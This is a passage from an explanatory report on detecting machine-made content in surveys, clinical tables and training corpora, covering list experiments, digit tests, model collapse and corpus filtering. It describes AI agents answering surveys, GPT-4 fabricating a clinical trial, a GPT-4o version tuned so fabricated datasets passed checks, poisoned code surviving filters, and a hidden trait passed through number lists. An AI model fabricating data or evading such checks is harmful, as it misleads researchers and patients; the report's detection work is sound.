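The same scores are more useful for estimating the share of machines in a sample. SPABD would flag 1.7% of a sample with 5% agents and 1.0% of an entirely human one, and about 1,400 respondents would be enough to detect that difference. The 1.0% rate is hard to establish, however. Five genuine respondents can anchor the score, but measuring how often real people exceed the threshold takes at least several hundred, and preferably a few thousand.

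Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms also combine each worker's behavior across hundreds of surveys, because a few workers account for most of the AI help. Payment decisions don't currently identify these workers, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a decision and came from surveys whose instructions visibly prohibited AI. Prolific's own AI detector covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed responses.

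### Counting without knowing who

Researchers can also measure AI use by asking people about it, but people may not admit to something that could cost them payment. A list experiment removes that reason to lie. One randomly chosen group sees a list of harmless statements, and a second group sees the same list plus a statement about using AI. People report only how many of the statements are true, so someone who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two. If the first group's average is 1.20 and the second's is 1.34, about 14% of people counted the statement about AI.

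Sehgal and colleagues ran a list experiment, in which participants report only how many statements are true of them, with 1,996 Prolific workers in July 2026. The sensitive statement was "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." Every participant saw two lists of three harmless statements, such as having started a study in the past month and decided not to submit it, and the researchers randomly added the sensitive statement to one of the lists. They averaged the two resulting estimates of how many workers had used AI. They mixed harmless statements that are commonly true with ones that are rarely true, because a participant who counts all or none of the statements as true reveals their answer to the sensitive one.

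The list experiment estimated that 14.2% of workers had ever used AI on a study (95% interval 9.7% to 18.7%). Another 504 workers answered the question directly, and 11.3% said yes (8.7% to 14.3%). The difference could be chance, so there is no clear evidence that workers hid their AI use from the researchers.

The list experiment protects respondents' privacy but is much less precise than the direct question. It used four times as many people and still had a wider margin of error. By a rough calculation, it would need about ten times as many people to match the direct question's precision.

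Both estimates are probably too low. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% of the weekly users who donated their chat histories had used it on a study. If the donors were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of the workers should have said yes. They may not be typical, since they had each completed about 1,700 submissions on average, which gave them many chances to ask for help at least once. But people may forget asking a chatbot a single question two years earlier, and a list experiment can't correct for that. It also can't count autonomous agents, which have no reason to report themselves.

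### Comparing a sample with an outside benchmark

The remaining approach is to compare the sample with an independent source. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) checked whether each respondent in an opt-in sample appeared in a voter file, a database built from voter registration records. Anyone can join an opt-in sample to take surveys for small rewards, so people or programs that don't answer honestly can enter in large numbers. Pew calls them bogus respondents, whether or not they use AI.

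The survey took place in November 2024 with 11,114 respondents. Pew Research Center tested three kinds of screening on the same people:

| Screening method | Respondents kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trap questions with known answers | 9,151 | 82% |
| Automated prescreening by a survey company | 5,745 | 52% |
| Matching to a voter file | 3,977 | 36% |

Voter-file matching was the strictest test, and it made the survey less accurate because it removed valid respondents. Trap questions almost eliminated "yea-saying", the habit of answering yes regardless of the question, but Pew Research Center found that matching made yea-saying worse. Pew found the same pattern on a question about immigration for the tendency to pick whichever answer comes first.

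A match is decent evidence that a name belongs to a real person, but it doesn't show that this person answered the survey or paid attention. A failed match is weak evidence, because many real adults aren't registered to vote or have moved. To estimate prevalence from the 36% match rate, an analyst would therefore need to know how often genuine respondents match, just as they would need a detector's false-positive rate to interpret its count.

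Comparing the answers themselves with a benchmark can be more informative. The ideal benchmark is a random sample that answers the same questions at the same time, as in SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*. Fraudsters can't easily get into a random sample because people can't volunteer for one.

In April 2025, the Bible Society, a British charity, reported in *The Quiet Revival* that the share of people in England and Wales who attended church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, and that young people were attending more. The figures came from opt-in polls by YouGov, which surveyed 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024, according to the CNN reporter Lamb. With samples that large, a four-point rise is too big to be due to chance.

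The British Social Attitudes survey, which selects addresses at random, showed the opposite trend. OSV News' *Pew analysis shows no clear evidence Christian revival in UK* reports that the survey found 12% of adults were Christians who attended church at least monthly in 2018, and 9% in 2024. *No revival in sight*, from NatCen, which runs the survey, reports that 8% of adults attended Christian services weekly in 2018, and 5% in both 2024 and 2025. The survey isn't a perfect benchmark, because it replaced home interviews with online and telephone answers in 2020. That could explain some of the drop since 2018, but the survey shows no growth in the years since, including among people under 35.

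If fraudulent respondents caused the whole gap in 2024, their share must have been at least

(0.12 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09) = 3.3%

and this minimum assumes that every one of them claimed to attend church. But in 2018 YouGov's figure had been four points *below* the random survey's. If that offset had persisted, YouGov should have found about 5% in 2024, and the minimum would be (0.12 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 7.4%. The estimate depends heavily on how the two surveys would compare if neither contained any fraud, which nobody knows.

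The Bible Society withdrew the report in March 2026. In *Bible Society withdraws its “Quiet Revival” report*, Williams (2026), the society's chief executive, said that the charity had repeatedly sought and received assurances from YouGov over 15 months. Pew Research Center had already raised doubts in January 2026, when it pointed out that surveys with random samples showed no clear sign of a revival.

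YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* reports that the company could identify respondents in some demographic groups as fraudulent when it reanalyzed the data with better tools. The rate was higher than in its other polls of the time, and high enough to change the main result by a few points. YouGov had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly. The survey also had quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity, and YouGov says fraudsters target groups with few genuine respondents because they expect more surveys and rewards there.

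That concentration makes contamination more damaging but also easier to find. If fraudulent respondents are 3% of a sample and all of them claim to belong to a group that makes up a tenth of it, they are 30% of that group. Checking only that group uses a tenth of the respondents, but the tenfold rise in the fraudulent share more than makes up for the smaller sample. The survey could therefore be about a tenth as large as a check on the whole sample would need.

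The error therefore came from fraud and from controls that failed to catch it. YouGov doesn't mention AI, and it says that it can't determine the full effect because some of its newer checks can't be applied to old data. Christian Today's *Christians take stock after withdrawal of Bible Society's 'Quiet Revival' report* says that the missing safeguards were supposed to remove duplicate responses, participants outside the United Kingdom and people who had just clicked through the survey. Any of these could have raised the church attendance figure without a language model.

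## Checking numerical tables for fabrication

An item-level detector can score the words in an open-ended survey answer, but a row in a clinical table may contain only an age, a sex and two eyesight measurements. Many real patients could have exactly those values, so the row gives the detector almost no evidence. A few hundred rows contain much more, because even when every invented patient is plausible, the table as a whole can have the wrong mix of ages, or measurements that should rise and fall together but don't.

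### A trial that never took place

In November 2023, the Italian researchers Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in JAMA Ophthalmology that they had used GPT-4 to fabricate a clinical trial. It compared two types of cornea transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. They asked for data showing that replacing only the front layers of the cornea worked better than replacing its full thickness, and GPT-4 produced it. A real trial with 77 participants found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

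The journal Nature had Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and Zewen Lu screen the table. According to Hanson, in *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge*, they found patients whose names didn't match their sex, no link between eyesight before and after surgery, and too many ages ending in certain digits. Wjst, in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, got the table from the Italian team and found more problems. No cell was empty, many patients were exactly 17, some operations took place on weekends, and one measure of eyesight had only five different values.

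Of these flaws, only the mismatched names are visible in a single row, and one mismatch could be a typing error. A single weekend operation could be an emergency. But if GPT-4 generated dates without regard to the day of the week, about 29% of operations would fall on weekends, while a hospital doing planned transplants would have almost none.

A lack of empty cells is weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems. Gaps are normal in medical records, but many researchers drop the incomplete ones. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, started with 23,843 records of Japanese hip-fracture patients, 49% of which lacked at least one of the 12 values they needed. They dropped those records, so their table of real patients had no gaps.

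### Last digits

In most sets of ages, the last digit is close to random, and each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 10% of the time. The chi-square test measures how far the counts are from that. If O is the number of ages ending in a given digit and E is the expected number, then

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E, summed over the ten digits

In a table of 300 ages, E is 30. Suppose an analyst counts the following:

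| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 26 | 23 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 26 | 27 | 50 | 46 | 22 |

The 50 ages ending in 7 contribute (50 − 30)²/30 = 13.3, the 46 ending in 8 contribute 8.5, and the total is 28.3. Random digits give a total above 16.9 in 5% of tables and above 27.9 in one table in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 44 sevens and 41 eights, the total would be about 14 and the table would pass. With those same proportions in 3,000 ages, the total would be about 137.

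The test assumes that nothing else makes some digits more common, which fails if the ages cover a narrow range. In a trial whose participants are spread evenly from 20 to 35, the digits 0 to 5 each occur at two ages and the digits 6 to 9 at only one. With 300 participants, the total would average about 37 even though every age is real. An age limit can also cause ages to cluster. The many 17-year-olds in the GPT-4 table would produce an excess of sevens even without a preference for that digit.

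Rounding is the most common honest cause of a false alarm. A nurse who reads blood pressure to the nearest 5 will record only values ending in 0 or 5. *Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection* screened the last digits of the daily test counts that test centers billed for, and treated an excess of zeros and fives as a sign of manipulation. That is reasonable for a count that determines a payment, but not for a person's weight, which is often rounded. The study also classed the 10% of centers with the highest chi-square values as conspicuous, a rule that would flag centers even if none had manipulated their counts.

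Even experts have disagreed about whether a set of last digits should be uniform. A 2004 paper questioned the last digits of statistics published in Nature. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* showed that the paper had used a test unsuited to digits, and that a correct test found no significant deviation. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* then added 190 more p-values, and the combined 371 failed the chi-square test, with 54 ending in 1 and only 22 in 9. This deviation may be harmless, because the last digit of a p-value such as 0.02 is also its first nonzero digit, and low first digits are naturally more common.

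### Measurements that should move together

Fabricated data can have a realistic distribution in every column but unrealistic correlations between columns. An analyst can check for this by comparing the correlation between each pair of columns with the same correlation in genuine data. If the true correlation between two measurements is 0.5, about 95% of samples of 300 patients will give a value between 0.41 and 0.58, so a value near zero would be very suspicious.

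The hard part is knowing what the correlation should be. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) describes a method that collects the correlation from many earlier studies and checks whether the suspect value falls within their range. Large clinical trials provide their own reference because they recruit patients at several hospitals, so monitors can compare the correlations at each site with those at the others, according to *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*.

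Without such a reference, experts can disagree about the same table. Wilkinson and Lu counted the lack of correlation between eyesight before and after surgery as a flaw. Wjst does not expect a strong correlation, since a transplant is meant to change the patient's eyesight, and he found no major fault in the correlations overall. He notes that a genuine clinical dataset would help. If an analyst has one, the two-sample tests described under "Testing whether two datasets come from the same source" also apply.

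### Trial groups that are too alike

Randomized trials allow a check that doesn't require outside data. Because chance decides which group each patient joins, the groups should differ a little before treatment starts. Someone who invents the data may make them nearly identical.

Suppose a trial has two groups of 150 people, whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The difference between the groups' average ages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/150) = 1.15 years. Chance would produce a difference of 0.1 years or less in about 7% of trials, so a match that close is unremarkable. The British anesthesiologist John Carlisle developed a method that combines such probabilities across all the baseline variables, the characteristics that researchers record before treatment. It converts each probability into a position z on a standard bell curve and computes

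Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

for k variables. A probability of 7% corresponds to a z of −1.48. If seven variables all matched that closely, Z would be −1.48 × 7/√7 = −3.9, which would happen by chance about once in 23,000 trials. Converted back into a probability, a result near 0 means that the groups are too similar, and a result near 1 means that they are too different.

Carlisle used this approach on one researcher's trials in 2012, and the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026). He then tested 5,087 published trials in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). By chance, 10% of trials should have a p-value within 0.05 of 0 or 1, but 15.2% of unretracted trials and 43% of the 72 retracted trials did. Retracted trials made up only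 4% of those flagged, so the method is much better at showing that something is wrong with the literature than at identifying fraudulent trials.

Klang and Olsson applied the method to 568 trials from all areas of medicine and found 26.2% at the extremes, with 7.9% too similar, against an expected 5%, and 18.3% too different. Some trials had simple errors. Confusing the standard deviation with the standard error, which is much smaller, could explain 9 of the 45 trials that were too similar and 23 of the 104 that were too different.

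The formula also assumes that baseline variables are unrelated. Heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure, so groups that happen to match on weight are more likely to match on blood pressure too, and the formula counts much of the same coincidence twice. Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, simulated properly randomized trials and found that even moderate correlation could greatly increase false alarms. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all variables, the share of trials whose groups were too similar fell to 3.3%, below the level expected by chance, while a correlation of 0.2 left it at 6.0%. Rounded averages also cause problems. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* therefore replaced the theoretical distribution with one from a large number of genuine trials, used as a reference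 corpus.

### Benford's law

Benford's law concerns first digits. In many collections of numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Benford's law predicts that 30.1% of first digits will be 1 and 4.6% will be 9. The shares differ because many quantities, such as city populations, spread over several powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10, and the stretch from 9 to 10 takes up only 4.6%. An analyst can compare the observed first digits with these shares using a chi-square test.

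Most medical and psychological measurements don't meet the conditions for Benford's law. Crone and Green say the values should ideally run from 1 to 100,000 with little rounding, can't follow a bell curve, and must number at least 250 for a useful test. Age is a poor fit because at least half of the real hip-fracture patients in Momosaki and colleagues' sample were between 81 and 91, so their ages began with 8 or 9, while the law predicts that under 10% of numbers do. Wjst ruled out the law for the GPT-4 trial and instead tested the second and third digits of two variables, finding that they weren't evenly distributed.

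Even on suitable data, the result can depend on the version of the test. In *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford’s Law*, one form of the chi-square test flagged data with known problems and another did not.

### People invent data too

These tests look for data that no ordinary study would produce, whether a person or a machine made it up. In a 2021 audit, editors of the journal Anaesthesia examined patient-level data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They found false data in 44% of the trials, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

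More recently, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two public tables of supposed stroke and diabetes patients and could not establish where either came from. Researchers had used the tables to build prediction models in 125 studies, and there was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reported that the tables contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values. These are good reasons to distrust the data, but they don't show that a language model produced it.

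### What newer models produced

In 2023, Wilkinson told Hanson that every GPT-made dataset he had checked would fail even modest scrutiny. Results since then are mixed. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) reports 304 checks on 12 datasets that GPT-4o made for three fictional eye studies. The checks found 103 signs of fabrication (33.9%), including mismatched names and sexes, weekend visits, very weak correlations and repetitive last digits. A version of GPT-4o customized to avoid such flaws then made 12 more datasets. Another 304 checks found only 14 signs in these (4.6%), and four of the datasets passed as authentic. If every check were a statistical test at the 5% level, genuine data would produce about 15 signs.

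Momosaki and colleagues tested three models in September 2026. They gave each one the averages, spreads and ranges of real hip-fracture data, but not the correlations, and asked for a table of 1,000 patients with clinically plausible relationships between the columns.

| | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in column means (standard deviations) | – | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
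| Average error in correlations (36 pairs) | – | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Correlation of rehabilitation amount with length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Correlation of days to rehabilitation with days to surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |

A second random sample of 1,000 real patients would differ from the first by about 0.8 × √(2/1,000) = 0.036, both in its means and in its correlations. The models' errors in correlations were about three times as large as chance would produce. Gemini's means were suspicious because they matched the real ones far more closely than those of another real sample would. Checking single rows again revealed little. Claude gave 24 patients more rehabilitation than their stay allowed, but the other 976 passed that check. Each model produced only one table, so these figures are not enough to rank the models.

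In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) studied results tables in language-processing papers. Three doctoral students who judged such tables one at a time reached an AUROC of only 0.66. The researchers then trained a classifier on 976 papers fabricated by GPT-4o and 1,012 real ones. The fabricated tables were tidier, with more repeated values, more sorted columns and fewer decimal places. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.987 on GPT-4o's papers but 0.883 on those by the newer GPT-5.2. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human papers, the share of fabricated papers it caught fell from 93.3% to 21.8%.

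Huang, Peng and Qu emphasize the mismatch between a table's conventional headings and its unusual numbers, measured with perplexity. Used alone, that mismatch gave an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the language model that measured it. Layout features, such as the number of rows and columns, reached 0.963 without using the table's values. Much of what the classifier learned could therefore be GPT-4o's table format, which may explain part of the drop on GPT-5.2.

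Physical measurements allow a stricter check. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had a language model write programs that generated readings from an electrical circuit, and compared these with real readings. In the real data, resistance typically differed from voltage divided by current by about 0.006 ohms, because instruments are imprecise. In the generated data, the difference was about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is the computer's rounding error. A real table would match just as closely if a researcher had calculated resistance from voltage and current. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't generate valid data for truly new experiments, but one circuit is weak evidence for that.

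### Averaging over many images

The same reasoning works for pictures. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a blind survey of 250 scientists in which experts correctly told real microscope images from AI-generated ones only 40% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. But an image generator can leave a faint pattern at the same pixel positions in every picture it makes. To find it, an analyst subtracts a smoothed version of each picture from the original, which leaves a noise residual, and then averages the residuals over many pictures. Averaging divides the random noise by the square root of the number of pictures but leaves the fixed pattern the same size. If the pattern is one-twentieth as strong as the noise in a single picture, the two are equal after averaging 400 pictures, and after 10,000 the pattern is five times as strong. Analysts need genuine photographs for comparison,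 because a digital camera's sensor also leaves a fixed pattern.

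## Curating training data and the risk of model collapse

Companies that train language models collect billions of web pages, and many machine-made pages look fine individually, as GPT-4's invented patients did. Developers have an extra reason to care about these pages because they can contribute to model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models that train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. How much effort developers should spend on finding machine text, and what they should do with it, depends on how serious this risk is.

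### Collapse in a bell curve

The simplest model that can collapse is a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose only parameters are its mean and variance. The first curve is fitted to n real measurements by computing their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Each later curve is fitted the same way, but only to n new values drawn from the curve before it.

Each fit measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which is always a little closer to the sample than the true mean is. The expected variance therefore shrinks every round:

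expected variance after k rounds = σ² × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 100, the average variance shrinks by 1% a round and falls to about 60% of the original after 50 rounds. A few runs drift toward wider curves and raise that average, so the median run ends lower, at about 37%. The mean also wanders, and after 50 rounds it is typically about 0.6 original standard deviations from the true mean.

Rare values decline the most. Even if the mean stayed the same, a normal curve with 60% of its original variance would have 1.0% of its values more than two original standard deviations from the mean, down from 4.6%.

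Ilia Shumailov and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on a language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They further trained (fine-tuned) OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and so on. The model fine-tuned on real articles had a perplexity of 34, and those fine-tuned on generated text were 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the damage as rare events vanishing and the model's behavior narrowing.

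### Replacing real data or adding to it

Shumailov's team mostly replaced each generation's data with the next. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance degraded only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that replacement is unrealistic, because the old web doesn't disappear when new pages arrive. They trained each model on the real data plus all the synthetic data generated so far. Collapse did not occur in their experiments with text, images and molecules, and they proved that for linear regression the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are.

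The bell curve shows why. If every round adds n = 100 synthetic values to the accumulated data, the batch in round k makes up only 1/k of the total, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(nk²) instead of 1 − 1/n. These losses shrink so fast that the expected variance is still 98.4% of the original after 50 rounds, and it would stay above 98% however many rounds followed.

But the synthetic values add no information about the world. After 50 rounds the pile holds 5,000 values, of which 100 are real, and the squared error of the fitted mean is about 1.6 times what it was after the first fit. With 5,000 real values, the error would have been a fiftieth of the first fit's. The model hasn't collapsed in the sense of getting steadily worse, but its squared error is about 80 times what 5,000 real values would have given.

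Much of the dispute over model collapse comes from differing definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. Others reserve the term for models that degrade until they are useless. In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions.

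### Can a small share do harm?

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues replied to the optimists in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) by proving, for a regression model, that a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop the model from improving as its training set grows. According to *Context Collapse*, as little as 0.1% is enough.

As with prevalence estimates, more data removes random error but not bias. Suppose someone estimates a mean from data that is 1% synthetic, and the synthetic values are off by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The estimate then has a bias of a thousandth of a standard deviation, however much data there is. Random error falls to that level at a million values, and after that, more data of the same mixture helps little. If only 0.1% of the data is synthetic, that point comes at about 100 million values. This limit on further improvement is much milder than model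 collapse. The example assumes that the synthetic data have a fixed error that the learner can't recognize and discount.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A Tale of Tails* (2024), found several kinds of decay, both in theory and in experiments with an arithmetic task and the language model Llama 2. In some cases, models "un-learned" skills.

By October 2026, researchers agreed on many of the factors that affect model collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data kept, and how the training set grows. It adds that even accumulating data avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

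Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), on a type of model often used to generate images, found that output stayed stable when 90% of each round's training data was fresh and real. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data are not enough, and concludes that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews results in which a small share of synthetic data did significant harm in some settings and careful use of synthetic data helped in others.

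For a bell curve, a small share of real data stops the loss early. If 10% of each round's 100 values are fresh and real, and the latest model supplies the rest, the variance settles at about 95% of the original and the squared error of the mean at about five times that of the first fit. Whether a fivefold error counts as collapse again depends on the definition.

### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers also train on machine-made text deliberately, because they are short of good human text. One common method is to have a model rewrite real web pages. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), a team led from Meta, trained more than 1,000 language models to compare natural text, rewritten text, generated textbooks and mixtures. Models trained on rewritten text alone learned no faster than models trained on web text. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one third rewrites and two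 thirds web text reached the same quality 5 to 10 times faster. Mixtures with generated textbooks did show signs of collapse.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) compares rewriting with repeatedly training a model on the same natural text. Using only natural text gave worse results after three passes. The best share of rewrites grew with the scale of training and differed among mathematics, code, question answering and general web text.

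Machine origin alone is a poor reason to discard a document. A developer who uses a model to rewrite human-written pages knows which model produced the rewrites, which page each one came from, and what share of the training data they make up, but knows none of this about machine text collected from the web.

### What is already in training corpora

FineWeb is a public training corpus filtered from Common Crawl's monthly crawls. Jenna Russell and colleagues released WildAI, a collection of FineWeb documents with authorship labels from the detector Pangram. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) drew 1,001,145 documents from WildAI to train their own detector, and 56% of their main training set was labeled as AI-written.

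That 56% is not FineWeb's machine-written share, because Rajendhran and colleagues kept only English documents of at least 500 words in eight formats, dropped those with a mixed label, set aside human documents for calibration, and roughly balanced their test set. Their numbers do establish that Pangram classifies at least about half a million FineWeb documents as entirely machine-written. The best available guide to the share is the web itself. Working backward from the growth rates of Visokay and colleagues gives an estimate that roughly 14% of Common Crawl's pages contained machine text in mid-2025, when FineWeb's newest crawls took place. FineWeb's quality filters could have made its own share higher or lower.

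The labels are also less certain than they look. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a newer version, on 500 documents that version 3.3.2 had labeled as AI. On average, it attributed only 68% of each document's text to AI. For 500 documents labeled as human, it attributed 99% of the text to people. Updating the detector could therefore noticeably change estimates of how much of FineWeb is machine-generated.

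Ordinary quality filters don't solve the problem. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages. In two crawls that supplied FineWeb with more than 443 million documents, it found one surviving maze page, a word salad that the language filter classified as English with 98.5% confidence. The filters had removed about 97% of the archived maze pages, but defective code from another tool, Poison Fountain, survived the filters for a code corpus 93.6% of the time.

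### Filtering and reweighting single documents

The most direct response is to run an item-level detector on every document and remove what it flags. *Code2Doc* (2025), a dataset of software documentation, did this with simple rules and flagged 387 samples, or 2.9%. One signal was "perfect structural completeness", meaning that a description had nearly all the standard parts, such as parameters and examples. Careful programmers also write documentation like that, so such a filter may remove some of the best human work.

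George Drayson, Emine Yilmaz and Vasileios Lampos (2025) proposed a gentler method in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They trained a detector and used its scores to resample the training data, so that documents likely to be human-written appeared more often. In tests on four models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, resampling prevented collapse, and the models did better than ones trained only on human text, which suggests that some of the synthetic text was useful. The models were very small by 2026 standards, and they trained on text from their own earlier generations, while the web contains text from many models.

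If 20% of a corpus is machine-written and the detector has 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, as in the essay example, deleting every flagged document lowers the machine share to 4.9%. Keeping flagged documents but using them a tenth as often lowers it to 6.7%. The second approach reduces the machine share nearly as much and keeps the human documents that the detector flagged by mistake.

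Those mistakes are more common in some kinds of writing than others. Deleting everything that Open Pangram flags, for example, would remove more than a quarter of the human pages that mix English with another language. It would also remove human pages at the highest rate from the most central websites, which a developer would probably most want to keep. Filtering would leave other languages more contaminated than English, because detectors miss more machine text in those languages. Visokay and colleagues found that even Pangram 4 caught only 71% of machine text in their non-English tests. Removing the most machine-like human writing could also make the data less varied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites 2026 work in which biased selection of samples accelerated collapse.

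Filters also act on wording, but a developer may care more about content. When a model polished or paraphrased human documents, Pangram 4 labeled only 44% of the results as human. Rajendhran and colleagues' detector, which judges an outline of a document's ideas, labeled 95% as human. Dycke and colleagues separate definitions based on whether a person produced a text from definitions based on whether it resembles human text. Resemblance is what matters for the narrowing of the bell curve, since the next model is trained only on the text.

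The best detectors now very rarely mistake human text for machine text, but scoring a whole corpus with them is expensive. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on 9,687 human documents in English. Pangram 4.1 flagged none, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. At standard prices, Pangram costs $376 per 1,000 documents and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27. Scoring the 443 million FineWeb documents from just two crawls would cost about $167 million with Pangram or $12 million with GPT-6.1 Sol, if they were as long as the test documents. Scoring a random sample of 10,000 documents with Pangram costs $3,760 and estimates the share it would flag in the whole corpus to within about one percentage point.

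### Judging sources and crawl periods

A developer can also judge whole websites, as He and Govindan's classifier does. This improves accuracy because one site's pages usually share an origin. A threshold on single-page scores caught only 87% of the pages on machine-dominated sites. Dropping the whole site also removes the pages that the threshold missed.

The remaining errors are systematic. He and Govindan looked at the 20 older sites that their classifier wrongly flagged. One was htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible, a text that language models have memorized. Another was an HP shopping site, where the software had mistaken legal disclaimers for the main text.

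Site-level verdicts also cover only part of the web. He and Govindan started with about 1.3 million sites, but only 117,069 (9%) had the 15 usable pages that the classifier needs. Many of the rest are probably small-business and personal sites on the web's periphery, where Visokay and colleagues found the highest share of machine-generated content. For those, a developer has to rely on estimates for a whole group of sites.

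Such an estimate can still guide the choice of data. Suppose a developer wants at most 10% machine text and can draw on two crawls, one from December 2021 with an estimated 2% and one from August 2026 with 23.6%. If x is the share of pages from the newer crawl, the mixture contains 2 + 21.6x percent machine text, so x can be at most 37%. The same calculation works for other sources, such as .gov and .com sites. A developer who uses nothing after 2021 avoids nearly all the machine text but loses every human page written since, so the model learns nothing about recent events.

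Population estimates don't justify deleting a particular page. If 23.6% of the newer crawl is machine-generated, a page removed at random would be human writing about three times out of four. Giving the whole crawl less weight reduces human and machine pages equally, so a developer who wants to treat them differently needs some evidence about each page or site, even if it is only a noisy score. The 10% target has no firm basis, because researchers still disagree about how much machine text is harmful.

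### Monitoring a whole corpus

Developers can track a corpus over time with an estimated machine share or with measures of variety such as the Vendi score. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, combine three measures into one contamination score: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Machine text should score low on the first and last, with fewer rare phrases. Write the three values as a list f, and let μ be their averages in text from before generative AI and Σ the table of their variances and covariances there. The score is

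s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This is called the Mahalanobis distance. With one measure, it would be the number of standard deviations from the human average. With three, it also accounts for correlations, so two measures that reflect the same feature don't count twice.

Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, which makes them look contaminated. A simple threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended. Myakala and colleagues brought the false-alarm rate close to its target for each kind of text by using a more stable estimate of Σ and setting the threshold from repeated random samples of clean text not used to compute μ and Σ. They then tried removing the highest-scoring slices of the corpus. Removing more than the machine-generated share risked discarding useful data, so a developer needs to estimate that share to know when to stop. In their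 small test, contamination had not lowered the trained model's accuracy, so they could not show that removing it helps.

### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

All these methods look for text that is worse or more uniform than human writing. A dataset can also carry something harmful that isn't visible in any single item. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers consisting of numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

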